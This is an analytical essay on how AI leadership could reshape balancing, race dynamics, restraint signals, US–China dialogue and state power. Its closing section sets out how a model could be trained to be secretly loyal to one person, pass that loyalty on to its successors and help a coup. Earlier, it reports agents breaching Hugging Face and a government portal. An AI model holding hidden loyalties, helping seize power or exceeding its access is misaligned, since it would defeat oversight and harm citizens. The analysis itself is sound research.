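*The Security Curve and International Politics* represents Waltz's warning about coalitions against the strongest state as a parabola. A state becomes safer as it grows stronger up to a point, after which more strength makes it less safe. Security would presumably rise again if a state could become too strong for any coalition to stop. A leader in AI would then be in most danger while it was strong enough to provoke a coalition but not to withstand one, and would have a reason to get through that stage quickly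 or in secret.

States sometimes fail to balance against a rising power. Between 230 and 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals and unified China. The rivals had formed several coalitions against Qin during the previous century, but Qin bribed or threatened the members separately and the coalitions fell apart. This is an exception to the conventional wisdom, described in The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014), that every great accumulation of power eventually collapses because others succeed in balancing it.

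### Why nobody balanced against the United States

*Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that after the Soviet Union dissolved, Waltz and other realists expected new great powers to challenge the United States soon. No coalition of challengers formed, and *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, treats this as a puzzle for balance-of-power theory.

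Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that the American lead was so large, and covered so many kinds of power, that a challenge would be futile for decades. Geography also made a challenge harder. Russia, China, Japan and Germany are close to one another, so any of them that armed heavily would alarm its neighbours before it caught up with the United States, across an ocean. Wohlforth concluded that a world with one great power was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal.

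Each potential member of a coalition would also prefer to leave the work to the others. *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue about a book by Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, notes that the European Union, China and others together had easily enough wealth to balance the United States. But European opposition to the Iraq war in 2003 led only to a small meeting that critics mocked as the "chocolate summit".

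Wohlforth's prediction has lasted better than Waltz's, though China has since become much stronger. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) accept that the American lead has shrunk but maintain that other countries still can't match it through alliances or arms. A Cato Institute paper puts the threshold for being a great power lower than crude measures of output suggest, because geography, nuclear weapons and a diverse economy also count. The two sides partly disagree about what balancing has to achieve. China can't match the United States around the world, but it can inflict heavy losses in a war near its own coast.

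### Power and threat

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not simply against power. A state is more threatening if it has large resources, is nearby, is well equipped to attack and appears to have aggressive intentions. This explains why western Europe sided with the United States against the weaker Soviet Union after 1945. It also offers a different reason why no coalition formed against the United States in the 1990s, which is that most rich countries did not expect the Americans to invade them.

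Walt and Wohlforth would expect different reactions from other states if the leader started behaving badly. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Several of them had sent small groups of soldiers there, and the EU considered retaliatory tariffs. Trump dropped the threat within days. American power had hardly changed that month, so Walt's theory explains the Europeans' reaction better. But they stayed in NATO and kept buying American weapons and software, as Wohlforth would expect.

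A large lead in AI would probably look more threatening to other states than the American lead did in 1999. Distance would reassure them less, because cyber attacks can cross an ocean in less than a second. They would also have trouble judging what the AI could do, and might plan for the worst. But a leader that used its AI mainly to cure diseases and sell cheap services might seem harmless for some time.

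### How large a lead would be too large?

A rough calculation shows when a coalition would fail. Suppose the leader has a share *s* of the world's power, and a coalition can bring together a fraction *e* of everybody else's. The coalition can match the leader only if

*e* × (1 − *s*) ≥ *s*

so the leader is out of reach once its share exceeds *e*/(1 + *e*). If the others combined perfectly, the leader would need more than half of the world's power. If they could combine only half of what they had, it would need more than a third, and if they could combine only a quarter, more than a fifth. There is therefore no single size of lead at which balancing fails. A leader can also lower the threshold by making sure that many of the others are its allies.

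If power were proportional to economic output, a state with 26% of the world's output would already be stronger than a coalition that combined a quarter of the rest. To become stronger than one that combined half, it would need to grow by 30% a year for about a year and a half while everyone else grew by 3%, or by 100% a year for about six months. Coalitions have usually taken longer to form. Germany unified in 1871, but France and Russia did not complete their alliance against it until 1894. The western allies founded NATO sooner, but still four years after the Second World War. However, the leading state would need time to convert output into weapons, and rivals who took forecasts of AI seriously could start preparing before the growth began.

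If computing capacity is the better measure, the United States' lead is already too large for a coalition to match, since on Segal's figures all other countries together have only a third as much. Allies can share a model more easily than an army, but sharing the second-best model does not give them a better one.

These calculations concern matching the leader, which is harder than refusing to obey it. A state might become too strong for others to balance against and still be unable to command nuclear powers such as North Korea. The United States was in this position after 1991, and a large lead in AI could easily put a state there again.

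### Three possible orders

Rivals might catch up and restore a balance, probably between two great powers. Segal already calls the AI world bipolar, and counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and three from Europe. Tugendhat reaches a similar conclusion in *The New Bipolar World of AI* by defining sovereignty in AI as the ability to build, run and secure the most capable systems, not just use them.

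A second possibility is one dominant power among states that remain sovereign. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, though Turkey was an ally and the United States had offered it billions of dollars. The United States changed its plans. Anarchy survived even at the height of American dominance, since a much weaker state could refuse the United States without being punished for it.

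The third possibility is hierarchy, in which the leader could have ordered Turkey to open its border. Anarchy would then have ended, at least between the leader and the rest, even without annexations or a world parliament. The Soviet Union left Czechoslovakia formally sovereign but invaded in 1968, when it disliked the government's reforms. Segal mentions that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models during a dispute. If a country's tax office, hospitals and army all depended on the leader's AI, its government might keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations but have little ability to disobey.

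States might also stop performing the same functions as one another, which Waltz thought impossible under anarchy. A country with no hope of defending itself could disband its army and leave its security to the leader, much as a city relies on its national government for defense.

### Would states want to rule the world?

In Mearsheimer's theory, which Snyder reviews in *Mearsheimer's World*, only the oceans stop a great power from seeking safety by dominating more than its own region. If AI removed that obstacle, a great power should, by the same reasoning, try to dominate every other state, since a state with no possible challenger would be completely safe from other states.

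Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI and global hegemony. He contrasts the strong likelihood that AI will be used in war with Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for everyone's benefit. If Tinnirello is right that the international system makes states insecure, a government could agree with Bostrom and still seek supremacy, because it could not be sure that its rivals agreed too. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the change from anarchy to hierarchy.

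In a 2024 essay, the political theorist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh connect the control of superintelligence to republican constitutionalism. Deudney explained the republican theory in *Bounding Power* (2007), where he argues that people can lose their security under anarchy, because nobody restrains an attacker, or under hierarchy, because nobody restrains the ruler. Republics try to avoid both dangers by dividing power among institutions that can check each other. For superintelligence, this could mean requiring several governments to approve its most dangerous uses, so that no single government could turn it against the rest.

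The republican solution assumes that people can understand what they are checking. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always assumed that governors and governed have comparable minds. A parliament can question a minister because its members can follow the answers. They might not be able to follow the reasons for a superintelligence's advice, and would then have to trust another AI to explain them. Dividing power among several institutions would help less if they all relied on the same system.

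Another reason to doubt that one state could rule the world is that rulers need cooperation and some legitimacy. In the 1930s, about a thousand senior civil servants ran British India, which had over 300 million people. They depended on Indian clerks, soldiers and police, and British rule became much harder to sustain as more Indians refused to cooperate. Governing opponents is harder than defeating them, even if, as *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues, any dictatorship or democracy that controlled superintelligence could defeat all opposition.

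Capable robots would weaken this objection if the leader wanted only foreign land or minerals. But a leader that wanted foreigners to buy its products, adopt its values or obey without constant surveillance would still need them to accept its authority. It might gain that acceptance by offering benefits such as a cure for cancer, since many governments would struggle to explain to voters why they had refused one.

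### Could the leader promise not to exploit its lead?

The leader might prefer to reassure other states, especially if they were considering attacking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. After a "power shift," consequences serious enough to restrain the country today may seem trivial because AI has made it far richer and stronger. A "type shift" is a change in its intentions, which may happen because new people take office or because the same people find dominance more tempting once they can have it.

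In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later a stronger Russia, under a different president, seized Crimea.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it avoid the cost by keeping its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No |
| Instalment cost | Later | No |
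| Tied hands | Later | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, because it gets some or all of the payment back |

Suppose peaceful leadership is worth 60 to the leading state and suffering a preventive attack is worth 20. An aggressive leader would get 100 from dominating its rivals, which a restrained leader doesn't want to do. To avoid the attack, a restrained leader would give up as much as 40 and an aggressive one as much as 80. Sunk and instalment costs therefore can't distinguish the two, because an aggressive leader would accept any loss that a restrained one would, then wait to dominate its rivals later.

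With tied hands, by contrast, the leader is penalized only if it breaks its word. In the example, a penalty above 40 would make even an aggressive leader prefer peace. But if AI made all the stakes ten times larger, the penalty would have to exceed 400. The usual penalty is a loss of reputation at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and a state that dominated the world would have little reason to fear what foreigners thought of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that an AI powerful enough to give a state supremacy abroad would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, so voters might not be able to punish them anyway.

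Laws could make a state's commitment to restraint somewhat more binding. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have applied to an attack that machines completed in an afternoon.

A reducible cost works like a deposit. The United States could place assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. Money would be a poor choice because AI might make the sum trivial, and if the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. Patell and Guest think chips are more promising. The United States could keep many chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked, and the host could destroy them if the United States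 broke its promise not to attack. A powerful leader might seize the chips first, but it would then have to surprise the host and the victim at the same time. It could also build enough new chips at home to make the deposit unimportant.

The most ambitious option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, AI systems might lack the ability to design certain weapons, or refuse to help use them against other countries. Weapons might fire only in response to an attack. These guarantees would still hold after both a power shift and a type shift, because they would not depend on what the leader wanted.

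Nobody knows how the leader could guarantee that it won't use its AI against other states. Developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse requests, and a rival would have to verify that there was no secret data centre running a different model. An AI that only did scientific research might still invent something its owner could use as a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions. Making an AI's behaviour permanent would be risky even if it were possible, because its makers might lock in a mistake.

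Weaker reassurance could still prevent a war, because the rival doesn't have to fully believe the promise. Before attacking, it would have to think that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States would get it and that the United States would then abuse it. If the rival thought each of these was 95% likely, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at 86%. If a promise lowered the last figure to 90%, the chance of all three would fall to 81%, just below the 83% that the declining state needed before attacking in the earlier two-year example. Patell and Guest add that promises may need to hold only until rivals catch up.

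But a small change like this would do little to prevent sabotage, which can be worthwhile at much lower odds. If the gap were already very large, only a physical restriction would help much. The leader would have to accept one while other states were still strong enough to inspect it and punish cheating, which is also when the leader would be most reluctant to give anything up.

### What middle powers can bargain with

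Most countries can't hope to lead in AI. Segal counts the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers. He says these powers hope to become strong in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. He warns that they may never catch up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. For now, several of them own things the leaders need.

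Other states get their most obvious influence over the leaders from chips. To make AI chips, the leaders need ASML's machines, Taiwan's factories and fast memory, which comes mostly from South Korean companies. But these suppliers also depend on the leaders. ASML's best machines contain American parts, which helped Washington persuade the Dutch government to block their sale to China. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, car makers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

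Minerals can give even a poor country influence. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled within the year. A leader with superhuman AI might find substitutes for cobalt, and eventually a way to do without ASML. States that supply what the leader needs would therefore have the most bargaining power early on, and less as the AI improved.

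Gulf states have cheap energy and money. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, more than five times the capacity of the largest campus operating in September 2026. The Emirates gain access to American chips and some ability to interrupt their use. The arrangement resembles Patell and Guest's deposit, but neither side intended it as a promise of restraint, and the Emirates rely on American protection.

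Territory matters as long as the leader needs bases, ports and cable routes, as Turkey showed in 2003 when it refused to let US troops invade Iraq from its soil. Nuclear weapons are likely to keep their value longest, because they are useful even if the leader wants nothing from their owner. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces and declared that both would respond to an extreme threat to Europe. In polling that year, about three quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own bomb. A large lead in AI could persuade more governments to want nuclear weapons, unless they believed the leader could disarm them.

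So far, most middle powers have combined some bandwagoning with attempts to become less dependent. In December 2025 Japan, South Korea, Britain and others joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI. South Korea has arranged to buy over 260,000 chips from the American company Nvidia, partly to develop its own models. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in September 2025. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together instead of each bargaining alone with a stronger country.

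Other states have not formed a coalition against either leader. A country that withheld its machines or minerals could lose access to the best AI while its neighbours kept their access, so each country has a reason to wait for another to act first. If they all wait until the leader no longer needs these supplies, they will lose their leverage.

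## Does self-interest tell states to race or to hold back?

Unlike most countries, the United States and China might each be able to build superintelligence first, so they face a choice between racing and holding back. Realists would expect each to do whatever best protects its own survival. From this premise, some writers conclude that the United States should race to build it before China, while others conclude that both countries should hold back. Writers on both sides mostly accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage. They disagree about how dangerous it would be to the state that built it, and about what the rival would do while it was being built.

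*Against racing to AGI* counts a state as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's developers. By this definition, a country can spend heavily on AI without racing, much as it can want economic growth without racing to a particular level of GDP.

### The case for keeping a lead

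The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it, so the survival of the free world would be at stake if China got it first. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could become permanent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

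Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. In a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the leader could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. A country with a rival right behind it might not dare to pause for even a few weeks. The United States could also use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

How much time a lead would give the leader depends on how fast the rival could catch up once the leader stopped. In Gan's model, a rival with more computing power catches up much sooner. This part of Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports keeping chips from China more clearly than it supports building superintelligence as fast as possible.

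Supporters of racing can also argue that holding back would achieve less than it seems to, because slowing down AI could slow down safety research too. As *Against racing to AGI* explains, safety researchers may need very capable systems, both to study and to help with the research.

### The case against

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, causing a war and losing control of the AI.

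The danger of losing is a weak argument against racing by itself, since a state that holds back while its rival races is even more likely to lose. The argument is stronger if the rival would race only because America did. Rendall and colleagues think China may be such a rival.

A race could cause a war because a state that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader. *The Manhattan Trap* identifies three conditions under which a state could race without much risk of such a response. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but racers assume that governments do understand. The state might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or its adversaries might expect to win, but then the race is close and the state may well lose.

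Racing could also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, because developers can build it faster if they don't take the time to make it safe. Competing states would have less time for safety research and would be less willing to share it. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it. This is a good reason to think losing control would be disastrous, but it doesn't show that losing control would be likely.

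Rendall and colleagues also think Aschenbrenner's plan skips difficult steps. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it at an acceptable cost. It would also have to want such a regime. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. A government might become more cautious once it saw the danger, but it would have to do so during the few months when its lead seemed most valuable.

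One recommendation is for states to share what they learn about making AI safe, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

### A game between two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how the same self-interest can lead to opposite choices. Two equal states each choose whether to race or hold back. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If only one state races, it wins, and if both make the same choice, they tie. A catastrophe subtracts *L* from each state's payoff, and its probability is 10% if one state races, 15% if both do and zero if neither does. A state that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.1*L*.

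| What a state can expect | *L* = 5 | *L* = 15 | *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other holds back | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| It holds back and the other races | −1.5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| Both race | −0.75 | −2.25 | −4.5 |

When *L* is 5, racing is best whatever the other state does. Both states therefore race and get −0.75, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how *Against racing to AGI* describes the situation as supporters of racing see it. When *L* is 30, holding back is best even if the other state races.

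When *L* is 15, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma and thinks it is the right model of a race to superintelligence. In this game it occurs whenever *L* is between 10 and 20. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

20/*L* − 1

At *L* = 15 this is one in three, but at *L* = 11 it is 82%. If the states fear catastrophe enough, they can hold back without being very sure of each other. This supports the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that an agreement can work with imperfect inspections.

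*The Manhattan Trap* cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. The paper suggests superintelligence could be an exception, since satellites can already detect the data centres needed to build it. But it acknowledges that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

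Making AI safer could also make states more willing to race. If the probabilities of catastrophe were half as high and *L* were still 15, racing would again be best whatever the other state did. Both would race, and each would expect −1.125. That is better than the −2.25 each would expect from racing with the original probabilities, but worse than the 0 they could have had by trusting each other to hold back. Sharing safety research would therefore help most if the states were going to race anyway.

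Nobody can measure *L*, and it depends partly on values. *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, and compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that thought defeat was as bad as extinction would set *L* at 1 and race. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

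The choice also depends on how much a state values winning. A defensive realist would say that a state mainly wants to avoid domination by others. If winning is worth no more than a tie, each state prefers to hold back whenever the other does, however small *L* is. But if *L* is below 20, each will still race if it expects the other to. An offensive realist would say that a state values supremacy for the security it brings, so racing alone is tempting unless *L* is large. Supporters of an American race usually say that they want to prevent Chinese domination, not to dominate China. If they mean it, their problem is mostly whether each side can trust the other to hold back.

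### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model to ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. One state, the Frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the Laggard. Each can race or pause. The result depends on four variables:

- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything
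- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty, which in the model reduces the effect of a lead, or of racing, on who wins

A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds":

| World | What the states do | When it occurs |
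|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | They are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | The cost of catastrophe is higher, but not high enough for either to pause alone |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | The Frontrunner has a good chance of winning anyway and the Laggard sees a chance to overtake |
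| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The cost of catastrophe is very high |

The boundaries between the worlds follow from their formulas. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lower of the two values in their charts. The states are then in Preemption if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony if it is worse than that.

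Subversion requires a gap between the states. Suppose the Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, with the other settings unchanged. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the Frontrunner pauses whatever the Laggard does. But the Laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leader that paused for safety could therefore encourage its rival to take more risks.

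These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys. In one of them, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But respondents estimated how likely a disaster was, not how much a pause would reduce the risk.

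The assumption that a pause removes all the risk especially favors a moratorium. If a winner that paused still had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing gave the same advantage as before, the cost would have to be about 6, instead of 1.6, before level states would pause together. The model also assumes that one of the states eventually wins even if both pause, so it represents a temporary delay that makes superintelligence safe rather than a permanent ban.

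Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when researchers signed public warnings, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety and several countries founded AI safety institutes. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, so recognition of the danger has not grown steadily in Washington.

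*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote this preprint, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the agreement among the three papers is not independent confirmation.

### When a state's survival depends on its rivals

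John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", doubted that states could go on protecting themselves. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he argued that people accept the authority of whatever political unit can protect them. Castles provided this protection in the Middle Ages until gunpowder made them useless. Larger states then protected people behind a "hard shell" of fortresses and armies along the frontier. Blockades, foreign propaganda and bombers weakened this shell, and Herz thought nuclear weapons had destroyed it, since even the strongest state could no longer stop an enemy from killing most of its population.

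Yet territorial states survived, as Herz acknowledged in 1968 in *The Territorial State Revisited*. One reason is that deterrence partly replaced the protection that defensible borders had given them. But deterrence works only on people who can choose not to attack, so it would offer no protection against a superintelligence that a rival had accidentally lost control of. A country with the world's best army and a secure nuclear arsenal could still depend on a foreign laboratory's safety practices.

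The political scientist Nathan Sears made a broader version of this argument in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*. He thought humanity's ability to destroy itself had overturned established ideas about security and survival. The threats that concerned him included nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and AGI, according to Global Policy's *Nathan Sears*. No state can survive if humanity doesn't, so a state that puts its own survival first should also want to protect everyone else's. Sears thought states' failure to eliminate such threats was a problem for realism, since realists say states care most about survival.

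*The Manhattan Trap* replies that a state might reasonably accept a threat to humanity to avoid a more likely threat to itself. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will then build it. But China may reason in the same way. If both built one and each had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19%, so the United States would have gained almost nothing compared with the 20% risk of holding back.

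Some scholars want to replace national security with existential security. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes this as treating humanity as a single group that deserves to survive. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) is more critical, and notes that Sears relies on a theory in which calling something an existential threat helps to justify exceptional measures. Governments could use this justification against one another. For example, a state that claimed to be protecting humanity might bomb a foreign data centre but keep its own.

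### Have the two countries been racing?

Advice about racing makes sense only if governments have a choice. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), a post on a history blog, points out that it is odd for realists to urge states to pursue their interests if states do so anyway. If governments can do otherwise, realism leaves more room for institutions and customs than its advocates admit. The actions of the United States and China since 2024 are some evidence of how much choice the two governments have.

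American leaders have talked about AI as a race. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Biden and Trump both believed that the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

Biden's policy resembled racing as *Against racing to AGI* defines it. His government restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and later added more controls. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes an effort to help the American industry expand while holding China back. Transformer reports that by then several people in the administration believed AGI was close and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

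Trump loosened some of these controls. In May 2025 his administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer. In December it said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. A government that expected the winner of the AI race to rule the world probably wouldn't sell its rival the chips it needed to win.

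Trump's advisers had a different race in mind. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology and preferred Chinese companies to use American chips rather than develop their own. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Nvidia also lobbied against the controls, so the policy may partly reflect the company's interests rather than the government's judgement of what the country needed.

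China's published plans show little sign of a race to superintelligence. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also reports that the government has not tried to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

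Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Transformer, Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American companies and commentators have largely created the story of a race. Transformer's article comes from the same project. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that Altman's claim about China was a sales pitch.

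This evidence makes a Chinese race to superintelligence look unlikely so far, but a secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and realists distrust stated intentions anyway. China may also be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on more computing would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China might begin to race when it gets more chips, or when American talk of a race convinces it that it has to.

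### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, a newspaper reported Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two weeks later, in late September, he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI. In announcements printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and China called them the "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

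The channel addresses the kind of danger Sears had in mind, in which one country's accident harms another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that discovered such an intrusion might mistake it for an attack by another state, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

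Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. A country might also hesitate to admit an accident that revealed what its best AI could do.

On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way and the incident channel was still being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's reported remarks included any limit on AI development.

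Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. Talks about testing and accidents could make each country a little more confident about what the other is doing, without either giving up its place in the competition. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and both added thousands of warheads in between.

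## Would governments still hold the power inside their own states?

The American and Chinese governments can bargain over AI only if each controls what happens in its own country. Realists usually take this for granted. Mearsheimer compares states to billiard balls, which differ in size but whose internal makeup doesn't matter. This has always been a simplification, since governments have factions and people disobey them, but it works well enough if a ruler can raise an army, pay for it and get orders carried out. Rulers have always needed a great many people to do this, and superhuman AI might remove that need.

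### Soldiers, taxpayers and officials

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the history of European states by saying that "war made the state, and the state made war." His *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) describes rulers who mostly wanted to win wars and had no plan to build lasting institutions. To raise money for their armies, they set up tax offices, along with courts and registers to establish who owed what. Their subjects hid property, refused to pay or rebelled. Rulers often found it easier to bargain for cooperation than to force it, so they conceded assemblies that voted on taxes, and later legal rights, pensions and the vote. Sweden, for example, introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave most men the vote in 1909, after a campaign for "one man, one rifle, one vote".

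Rulers who needed people did not always treat them well. For centuries, the Russian tsars depended on serfs for soldiers and grain but gave them very little in return. Tilly's bargain also required that people be able to act together in refusing what rulers needed. If AI could fight, administer and produce, rulers would no longer need most of what people could refuse to provide.

### AI-enabled coups

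*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were deliberately slow to follow orders, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after his announcement.

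Davidson and his colleagues argue that this protection could disappear once AI surpasses the best human experts at strategy, cyber attack and weapons design. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to him. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them, and eventually to the systems the armed forces use. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves long enough to seize power with them. Davidson and his colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies.

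A coup plotter could gain by replacing human commanders with AI. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the commanders, they will probably all make the same choice, so a 10% chance that the model refuses would leave the plotter a 90% chance of getting past this stage. But if developers had trained the model to reliably refuse to help with coups, every copy would refuse.

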